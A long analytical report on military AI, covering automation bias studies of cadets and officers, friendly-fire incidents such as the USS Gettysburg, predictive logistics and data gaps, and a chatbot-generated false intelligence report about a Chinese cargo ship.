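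Just Security advises restricting a system to settings where its assumptions are likely to hold. Some US planners already think this way about the Pacific. They told Manson that in wartime they would accept more errors in a section of sea that civilian ships had had time to leave, because almost everything still there would be hostile. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, reports Manson's point that a miss at sea hits water, while a miss in a city hits civilians. The planners' argument depends on civilian ships staying away. If an area holds 95 warships and 5 fishing boats, a crude detector that flags every vessel is right 95 per cent of the time. If another 90 fishing boats come in, it is right half the time.

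## Why human review misses or catches machine errors

A model that fails in unfamiliar terrain does less harm if the people reviewing its output catch the mistakes. Judging reviewers requires both the share of wrong outputs they stop and the share of right outputs they stop by mistake. The second figure is needed because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but lets no right output through.

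Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, such as by firing at a lorry because the screen labels it a launcher, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Staff preparing the strikes that hit the school at Minab reportedly made an error of omission when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's output when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. It can be just as deadly if the rejected output was a correct warning about a school.

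### An aircraft-recognition test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

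People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After advice from the algorithm, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The evidence for the most knowledgeable group is limited, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

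Someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice from a machine has used it well, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Among people who had done badly when practising, corrections made up about half of the changes that affected accuracy for those with little AI background, and nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. Knowledge of AI seems to help people tell good advice from bad, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

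### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

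| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. It is the better measure of how often wrong advice misled people, because the other percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets were misled about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five, although both could check the answer for themselves.

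The rejection figures are probably much too high. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number in the table, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer, so a cadet who was right and kept the answer would appear to have rejected good advice. They also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. The comparison between cadets and civilians is more informative than the 44 per cent itself, and it shows no sign that cadets accept correct advice more readily.

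The definition also excludes some harm from wrong advice. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the machine gave the same answer, the participant had no reason to change it, and the round didn't count as automation bias. In a headquarters, this agreement could make an officer more confident in a wrong judgement.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising it, against the civilians' 52 per cent. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more conscientious ones.

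Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when advice came from a source described as well tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when it came from one described as still in training. Whether the source was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this pattern as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to ask how thoroughly a system has been tested. But in this experiment the "tested" advice was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were relying on a claim they couldn't check. A supplier that exaggerates its testing could mislead careful officers in the same way.

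The test could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst using Maven usually sees the label and the image together, so the label can more easily influence what the analyst notices. The experiment may therefore understate automation bias in real targeting.

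### Soldiers and officers

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026), came closer to real targeting by using a replica of a military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially clear when many civilians were likely to die. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

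These results are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But reviewers can approve fewer strikes without getting better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and wary reviewers refuse 200 at random. They stop about 10 wrong strikes and 190 correct ones, and 5 per cent of the strikes they approve are still wrong.

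When participants received more detail about the intelligence, the gap between human and machine sources disappeared. According to the abstract, these explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But details from an outdated record can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. An experiment would have to include recommendations known to be wrong to show whether explanations help reviewers reject them.

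Correct labels didn't help the Australian cadets, who could see the scene for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues compared clips of a stranger near friendly troops that had correct labels, incorrect labels or none, and found no statistically significant difference in the cadets' decisions.

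In one set of clips, cadets made the right decision much less often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and a correct label did not measurably improve their choices. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored every label. The study had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

Research on senior officers has mostly measured attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It was 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths.

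Lushenko writes in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that he surveyed a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers. He also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. The cadets were more willing than the officers to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

The officers don't trust AI unconditionally, but the survey told them how precise each system was, which they often won't know in war. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve the use of systems they distrust. They may do so because of orders, a deadline or the lack of an alternative.

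### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

The US warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and accounts differ on whether its computer had misidentified the aircraft. French and Lindsay write that the crew went along with the computer's mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

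The Vincennes case is therefore a poor example of automation bias, although people often cite it as one. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion. That label fits if the crew saw the correct information and dismissed it, but if they misread the display during the fight, they didn't necessarily distrust it.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet, according to the Navy investigation reported by Marine Corps Times. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

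The cruiser normally had two ways to recognise friendly aircraft. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query and checks for a coded reply. Link 16, a data network, shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft. Both had been unreliable for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working.

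A new watch had taken over while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know the IFF was faulty. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 95 of every 100 aircraft or missiles approaching the carrier are friendly. Working equipment gets a reply from 99 per cent of friends and never from an enemy, so about one friend and five enemies give no reply. A contact that gives no reply then has about a 16 per cent chance of being friendly. If a fault means that only half of friends are recognised, about 48 friends and five enemies appear as "unknown", and the chance is about 90 per cent. The new watch saw the same screen as the old one would have, but because it did not know about the fault, it could not judge how likely an "unknown" contact was to be friendly.

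The Washington Times cites other available evidence, "multiple data points" that should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. However, Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also lists radar problems on the cruiser and on an early-warning aircraft. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", which means crew members speaking up firmly when they think a decision is wrong.

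These errors occurred without AI. Telling crews to trust their equipment more might have saved the airliner but would not have protected the jets, and telling them to trust it less could have had the opposite effect. Both crews needed to know which information was reliable at that moment and to check it against another source before firing.

### Separate evidence and limited time

Suppose again, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer with a separate source, such as that morning's imagery, catches 80 per cent of the errors and leaves 10. A reviewer who sees only the stale record that caused the errors catches 10 per cent, perhaps because a few entries contradict themselves, and leaves 45. If the second reviewer reads more carefully and catches twice as many, 40 still get through, because careful reading can't reveal, for example, a new clinic that the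 record doesn't mention.

Reviewers also need time to consult the separate source. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts have 240 hours between them, or 14.4 minutes for each of the 1,000 recommendations if nobody takes a break. If an independent check takes 30 minutes, they can complete only 480. A random 480 would include about 24 wrong recommendations, and the reviewers would catch about 19, leaving 31 undetected. Comparing all 1,000 with the stale record would leave 45 undetected, but a commander might still prefer it because they could report that staff had reviewed every target.

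Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, doubts that people can double-check AI when its conclusions draw on thousands of data points. She is right that nobody could retrace all of that in 14 minutes, but a reviewer doesn't always have to. Someone checking whether a building is a school can look for a playground, however the model reached its answer. This works much less well for a claim such as "this man is a militant", which may have no comparable visible sign, so Khlaaf's objection is very hard to answer for such claims.

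### Why a usually accurate system hides its errors

Better software makes fewer errors but can make the remaining ones harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft test the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate, so the cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a system that is nearly always right.

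Habit is one likely reason reviewers miss machine errors. If 5 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who spends 14.4 minutes on each will see a wrong one about once in 48 hours of work, or once every four shifts. Nearly every check confirms the machine's answer, so checking starts to feel like a waste of time, and a tired reviewer with a queue of targets has a strong incentive to look less closely.

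Reviewers may also have good reasons to defer to the machine. Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer, working from separate evidence, is right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the reviewer will wrongly disagree with 95 of the machine's 950 right answers and rightly disagree with 45 of its 50 wrong ones. The reviewer is therefore right in only about a third of their disagreements. Always accepting the reviewer's answer would produce 100 errors, compared with 50 if the reviewer always deferred, although the review would then catch none of the machine's errors.

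The machine is more reliable than the reviewer in this situation, so a reviewer who defers to it isn't showing automation bias. The case for deferring gets stronger as the machine becomes more accurate. If it made 10 errors in 1,000, the reviewer would be right in only 9 of 108 disagreements, or about 8 per cent. Training people to resist automation bias won't solve this, and a reviewer who learned to overrule the machine more often would usually make things worse.

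Reviewers would do better to treat each disagreement as a reason to get more evidence. In the first case, investigating the 140 disagreements for 30 minutes each takes 70 of the 240 hours, which leaves about 10 minutes for the first look at each recommendation. If the investigations always find the right answer, the only errors left are the 5 on which the reviewer and the machine made the same mistake.

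To get this benefit, reviewers must record their own answer before they see the machine's, as the participants in the aircraft test did. They must also work from different evidence, because two answers based on the same stale record will usually agree even when both are wrong. All this takes time, and a commander who bought the software to process 1,000 targets with fewer people may not have 20 reviewers to spare or be willing to wait for them to finish.

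## Predictive logistics: when a forecast decides who gets supplied

Predictive logistics means estimating from data what units will need before they ask for it. It includes demand forecasting, which estimates how much fuel, ammunition or spare parts units will use, and predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it first. A wrong quantity in a supply plan looks much like a right one, whereas someone reviewing a target list has a specific building or person to check.

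### From records to a delivery

Demand models learn mainly from past consumption. *Tab2vox* (2022), a study of spare parts for military vehicles, lists 52 variables, many of them monthly figures for how much units used. Terrain also affects demand, because mountains wear out vehicle tracks. The model uses such data to estimate how many of each part units will need.

Software then turns the forecast into an order. Suppose a depot expects to issue 60 track shoes (the plates that make up a tank's track) a week, and deliveries take three weeks. It needs 180 to last until a new order arrives, plus a reserve of perhaps 40 in case demand is higher than expected. If the depot has 100 on the shelf and 50 on the way, the software orders 70. The size of the reserve depends on how often the army is willing to run out, which is a judgement like setting the threshold for a strike.

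Many spare parts are hard to forecast because units order them only a few times a year. If units need a gearbox in one month out of twelve, a model that always predicts zero is right in 92 per cent of months, but a depot that follows it never stocks the gearbox. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) therefore uses a target based on deliveries, which is to fill 80 per cent of orders completely across 80 per cent of the equipment fleets.

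*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, uses a tyre to explain predictive maintenance. Mechanics can wait for a tyre to burst, or replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. With predictive maintenance, software combines sensor readings with past records to estimate when a particular tyre will fail, and prompts a mechanic to change it shortly before.

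Near the front, a commander may receive the forecast as a recommendation. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026) describes how the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) might warn that a company will need fuel in 18 hours and suggest where to position the fuel. NGC2 was still a prototype in January 2026. By August it was ready for wider use, according to *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026).

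### Sharing out too little

Goldfarb and Lindsay's case for leaving logistics to machines fits a peacetime depot well, but it fits less well when supplies are scarce, because somebody then has to decide whose operation goes ahead.

Suppose three battalions each need 400 shells a day to attack, and their depot has 900. An equal split gives each battalion 300, and none of them can attack. Giving two battalions 400 and the third 100 allows two attacks but may leave the third unable to defend itself. The total shortage is 300 either way, so a program that minimises total shortage ranks the two plans equally. A program that minimises the largest shortage in any one battalion picks the equal split, which rules out every attack. If nobody considers this trade-off before the plan is issued, whoever set the program's objective has made a command decision, perhaps years earlier.

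Supply shortages limited military operations long before AI. GAO's *DOD’s High-Risk Areas* (2005) reports that shortages of track shoes and tyres hampered US operations in Iraq. GAO found that the Army had not done its annual update of war-reserve parts requirements since 1999, and that the reserves held too few track shoes, batteries and tyres for the start of the war. Government Executive's *Pentagon faulted for shortage of critical war supplies* (2005) lists five causes of the shortages, including inaccurate forecasts and inadequate funding. The Army had funded only about 24 per cent of its war reserves, a gap that a better forecast would not have closed.

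### A shortage that leaves no record

An artillery unit needs 400 rounds a day, but the depot issues only 250, so the unit fires 250. A model trained on the unit's usage records forecasts 250, and the depot sends 250 again. The unit is short 150 rounds a day, but the shortage doesn't appear in the data. The forecast looks perfect because predicted and recorded use match every day.

The records list what the depot issued, and the model uses this as its measure of what the unit needed. A bakery that sells out by ten o'clock has the same problem, because its sales records don't include the customers who left without bread.

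The error can also grow. If a tenth of the shells never arrive because the enemy hits the convoys, the unit fires 225 a day in the first month. The model then forecasts 225 a day for the second month, but a tenth are lost again and the unit fires about 203, so recorded demand falls while the shortage gets worse.

Walton College of Business' *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* describes Army models that use live consumption data to decide where to place supplies in advance. Live data shows a surge in firing sooner, but a unit that has run out of shells still looks like one that has stopped needing them.

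Recording requests as well as issues would reveal the missing 150 rounds, at least until units adapt. A unit that learns it gets only 62.5 per cent of what it asks for can request 640 rounds to receive 400, and the model then overestimates the unit's needs. Planners can avoid both problems by multiplying the number of targets in the mission by the rounds each one takes.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps is working towards this. Payne and Tan (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, describe plans to connect tables of the munitions each target requires to the corps's target list in Maven. When they wrote, the corps's forecast of ammunition use assumed that every day, each unit fires its entire controlled supply rate, a ration set when ammunition is limited. They call this "flawed" because it ignores how intense the fighting is. A forecast based on the ration also can't show how far the ration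 falls short of what units need. The corps's resupply forecast assumed that every planned delivery would get through, which Payne and Tan consider unlikely in a major war.

### Training seasons and early replacements

The best reported result for an Army forecasting model comes from peacetime. DVIDS's *Joint Munitions Command’s resupply model aims to revolutionize ammo logistics* describes a model that uses past consumption to plan ammunition deliveries to sites in the continental United States, and that staff can adjust for training schedules. The contractor LMI puts the model's forecasting error more than 40 per cent below the old system's. But training ranges book their firing in advance, which isn't possible when demand depends on an enemy, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform after the distribution shift from training to war.

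*The Future of Readiness* (Weinerth and Lovato, 2025) describes other Army models that will learn from 12 years of supply transactions. The developers plan to account for missions and the environment when forecasting demand for parts that take a long time to obtain. But the US Army fought no large-scale ground war in those 12 years, so the models would have few examples relevant to such a war, however many transactions they had.

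Maintenance records have a different gap. If mechanics replace every gearbox after 500 flying hours, the records show how many failed before then but not how many would have lasted 600. Statisticians can count each replaced gearbox as having lasted at least 500 hours rather than as a failure, but they still can't learn from these records how often gearboxes fail after that. In a war, crews may have to fly past 500 hours when spares run out.

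Replacing parts early also creates demand. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that most methods for spare parts ignore whether a part broke or a mechanic replaced it as a precaution. If a war interrupts routine servicing, orders may drop while breakdowns rise. Predictive maintenance makes the records harder to interpret. When a mechanic replaces a part because software predicted a failure, somebody has to inspect the old part to learn whether the replacement prevented a failure or the prediction was a false alarm, since the record is the same in both cases.

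### Ammunition resupply and the units' spreadsheets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine what AI would need to keep Army artillery supplied. Planners have to forecast demand, collect figures for each unit's stock and use, draft an order and plan its delivery. Maven already holds the planned targets, which helps with the forecast. The stock figures come from unit reports, which also project needs up to 72 hours ahead and have a reputation for being "incomplete and inaccurate". Planning the delivery also requires data on trucks, drivers, routes and threats, much of it in individual units' spreadsheets.

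The scheduling software is easier to get than the data. FedEx, UPS and Amazon already solve similar problems, but they can do so because they collect data on their own vehicles, warehouses and workers in real time. Military units often regard such data as local paperwork, and its owners worry that outsiders will misread it or find mistakes. The Pentagon has been telling them to share it for about 20 years. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce delivery plans in minutes once it has the data, but the system they propose doesn't exist yet.

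They illustrate the problem with an air strike that requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free. Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the database, the software can't determine whether they may use that missile, and someone has to ask the squadron. If the designers have the software treat a blank entry as "qualified", it may schedule a mission the pilots can't fly, but if it treats the blank as "not qualified", it may leave two suitable pilots on the ground.

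Some of the data is now reaching planners. In an exercise in May 2025, XVIII Airborne Corps briefly linked its artillery software to an ammunition display in Maven, but the connection kept failing. Payne and Tan report that in August, three companies' systems stayed connected throughout a five-day exercise, and one of them used the firing data to generate resupply options. Soldiers at the gun still entered the type and number of rounds by hand, so the corps needed the old reports to verify its stocks.

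The Army is expanding this work. The 4th Infantry Division used forecasting software from the company Air, formerly Govini, in an exercise in May 2026. The company says the software cut planning from days to minutes (ExecutiveBiz, *Air to Continue Supporting Army's NGC2 Initiative*). In September the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million to modernise ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). Neither report shows whether units received what they needed more often.

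### What auditors found

The Pentagon first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services still didn't regularly replace parts based on its forecasts, though they reported some successes. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours, and the Army believes the warning may have saved two lives. The Marine Corps reported 32 per cent less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months. The Navy introduced a predictive tool for its F/A-18 jets in 2019 and reported that incidents in which problems such as lack of oxygen impaired aircrew then fell by about 80 per cent.

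The gearbox case involves a specific fault that mechanics can examine. The other figures compare results before and after a change, so they may include the effects of other improvements. Only the Navy had measures designed to show what predictive maintenance achieved. By January 2026 the services had carried out 9 of the 16 recommendations in GAO's audit, but those for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps to set measurable goals were still open.

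Crews don't always follow the software. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, sailors didn't act on its prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. They acted on the prompts more often in a second trial, after engineers corrected the algorithms and the crew received coaching. Their early distrust was at least partly justified, and training them to follow the first version would have made things worse.

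Even a correct prediction is of little use without a spare part. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional parts for predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker, and that shortages limited predictive maintenance on the B-1 bomber. If only one spare gearbox is left, fitting it to an aircraft that may fail next week leaves another aircraft that already needs it grounded. A commander has to decide which aircraft matters more, because the model estimates only the risk of failure.

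At all five sites that auditors visited for a 2020 report, users of the F-35 fighter's logistics system, ALIS, said that electronic parts records were often wrong, corrupt or missing. ALIS then signalled that aircraft should stay grounded, often when mechanics knew that the parts were safe and correctly fitted. One site had up to 400 record problems a week. Bloomberg's *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says* reports an estimate that crews at one base spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand, roughly the work of two and a half to five full-time employees. One commander said that in a war his squadron would accept the risk and fly anyway, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The mechanics could overrule ALIS because they could inspect the aircraft, but a planner at a distant depot can't see the fire missions that a battery didn't carry out.

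GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Programme officials partly blamed years of underestimating how many spare parts the fleet needed. Mechanics also ordered more parts only after they ran out, although they had data they could have used to predict the best time to order. The Pentagon had no complete record of the parts it had bought or where they were. Corrosion, late software and limited factory capacity contributed too, so better forecasts would solve only some of the problem. The recovery plan needs an estimated $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031, about half of it for parts and repair materials.

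### Supply errors compared with targeting errors

Olsen argues that logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI, because its decisions concern readiness and resupply rather than lethal action. He is right about routine deliveries, where mistakes can be reversed, unlike a missile strike on a school. If software sends tyres to the wrong base, somebody there notices and a truck can move them the next day.

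The comparison is less favourable when supplies are scarce or slow to replace. Soldiers can die because the artillery supporting them has run out of shells. Buying a missing spare part can take anywhere from days to years, so an error in a peacetime forecast may limit what an army can do long after someone discovers it.

Supply forecasts can also affect targeting. Payne and Tan want planners to see what ammunition a target requires before they approve the attack. This could prevent a commander from planning strikes the corps can't sustain. But if the forecast wrongly shows a shortage of guided shells, planners may choose unguided ones, which are more likely to hit people near the target.

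Payne and Tan also hope that a battery's firing will one day automatically trigger a production requirement at a factory. If the battery needed 400 shells a day but the record showed 250, the factory would plan for 250. When someone noticed the shortage, extra trucks wouldn't help, because nobody would have made the missing shells.

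## AI in command and control: reports and plans written by models

Command and control is the process by which commanders understand a situation, decide, give orders and check that units follow them. Much of this work relies on documents such as intelligence reports, comparisons of possible plans and daily flight schedules. An error in one of these documents can mislead a commander about what is happening, unlike an error in a supply forecast, which results in the wrong number of shells.

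Language models and planning software now help to write military reports and plans. A language model produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, based on a request and any material supplied with it. It can summarise a hundred intercepted messages or put an analyst's notes into the required format. Planning software combines aircraft, weapons, routes and times, rejects combinations that break a rule (for instance, one in which a bomber would run out of fuel) and ranks the rest.

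The resulting plans are called courses of action. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the US Air Force team testing such tools, gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different help from tankers, jammers or cyber units. Ohlund argues in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account of one test, that software can work through many more of these combinations than a staff can, and so keep more options open as the situation changes.

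### How a score picks the plan

Software that ranks plans needs a way to score them. In a hypothetical example, it rates two plans from 0 to 10 on speed, crew safety and certainty about the target, then calculates a weighted total for each.

| | Strike tonight | Wait for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 4 |
| Safety of the crew | 6 | 6 |
| Certainty about the target | 4 | 9 |
| **Total if speed counts for 50%, safety 20%, certainty 30%** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
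| **Total if speed counts for 30%, safety 20%, certainty 50%** | 5.9 | 6.9 |

Both totals use the same plans and facts, but the different weights change which plan wins. A commander who asks for "rapid" action gives some guidance about the weights, but someone still has to decide whether that means 50 per cent or 30. If the software never generates the second plan, the weights make no difference.

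Adding up ratings also hides a plan's worst feature. If certainty about the target were rated 0, striking tonight would still score 5.7 under the first set of weights, because its speed rating would make up for it. A commander who sees only the total can't tell that the plan may hit an empty building or one full of people. A rule that rejects any plan below a minimum certainty would prevent this, but someone has to set the minimum.

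### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the error for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI format this conclusion as an official report and circulated it.

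Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to stop the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation, and the ship sailed on.

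CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one. An ordinary public chatbot is less likely because the intelligence was secret, unless the analyst pasted the material in. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the Pentagon has deals with several AI companies. Whether the tool was commercial or internal may make little difference to its accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

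TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* also says it is unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. None of these accounts explains what prompted the closer look. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

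The story has been widely repeated, but it comes from one newsroom and a few anonymous people. The central events are fairly well supported, because four sources described the interception. One of them said the report "almost started a war", but that depends on how China would have responded to a boarding.

Most outlets call the error a hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. They may be right, but outsiders cannot tell what went wrong without knowing the cargo, and each possible cause needs a different fix. The chatbot may have generated a link that appeared in none of its material. It may have misinterpreted a trade term that means one thing in a shipping office and another in a weapons laboratory, which would be context-insensitivity. Or a database entry may have been wrong, in which case a better model would have repeated the mistake.

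By CNN's account, judgement did pass to the machine for a while. An analyst is supposed to work out what a cargo is, but the chatbot's answer settled the question until other officials reopened it. Human review did catch the error, but very late, and one caught error doesn't show how many others got through. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had happened before in the intelligence services.

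People have made similar mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an error that, unlike the one about the ship, nobody caught in time.

### How a familiar format removes doubt

Before AI could write formal intelligence reports, an analyst had to, for example, look up an item on a manifest, find out who had ordered it and write up the result in the required form. This work eliminated many bad ideas, so readers had some reason to trust a report in that form.

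Suppose analysts have 100 suspicions about ships, of which 20 are correct. If they investigate each one and drop 76 of the 80 wrong ones, they send out 24 reports, and 83 per cent of those are right. If they instead ask a chatbot about each suspicion and then have it format the answer as a report, all 100 can go out the same afternoon, and only 20 per cent are right. These numbers are invented, and the second case is extreme because most analysts will still check some of their work. But the reports look identical in both cases, so commanders who learned to trust the format when analysts checked every suspicion can't see that the checking has stopped.

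Sentences also lose their doubt when they are shortened. Suppose a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, which can be used to enrich uranium or to pack cheese. There is a 50 per cent chance that the pumps are good enough for enrichment. If they are, there is a 40 per cent chance that the buyer has links to a nuclear programme, and if the buyer does, a 50 per cent chance that the pumps are for weapons rather than power stations. The chance that all three hold is 10 per cent. An analyst might write that the ship "may be carrying pumps of a type that could be used for enrichment". Someone shortening this will be tempted to cut "may", "of a type" and "could", because the sentence still reads well without them. A language model can write either version fluently, so readers cannot tell from the prose which one the evidence supports.

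This happens without AI too. CNN's sources spoke of components of a weapons programme, but according to TechRadar's headline, the false report put "nuclear arms on board".

Mixing secret and open sources makes the problem worse. Many readers of a report aren't cleared to see the intercept behind it, so they can't check the report against it. They may also give the conclusion extra weight because it rests partly on secret material, even if "nuclear components" was the chatbot's own inference from that material.

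Linking each claim in a report to the line of the manifest or the message behind it would let the next reader check the source. In the ship's case, someone cleared to see the manifest could have compared the listed cargo with the reported cargo before any aircraft took off. Another remedy is to require a confidence level in every report, which intelligence services often attach already, but this would be less useful because a chatbot can write "moderate confidence" without assessing the evidence.

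### What the Air Force tests measured

The best published figures on machine-made plans come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas that began in 2025. In DASH 2, developers from six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI, then built tools to help the crews choose a weapon for each target. DASH 3 covered full courses of action, with crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

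| | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce options | about 8 seconds | about 16 minutes |
| DASH 2: number of options | 10 | 3 |
| DASH 3: time to produce plans | under 1 minute | about 19 minutes |
| DASH 3: share of plans workable | 97% (best system) | 48% |

The DASH 2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. They don't match other official numbers well. Claude's times of sixteen minutes and eight seconds make the machines 120 times faster, but Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes Ohlund as saying they were 16 times faster. The Department of War's own summary, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options, while Claude's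 figures give just over three times as many. The officials may have been describing different tools or tasks. The machines were clearly much faster, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

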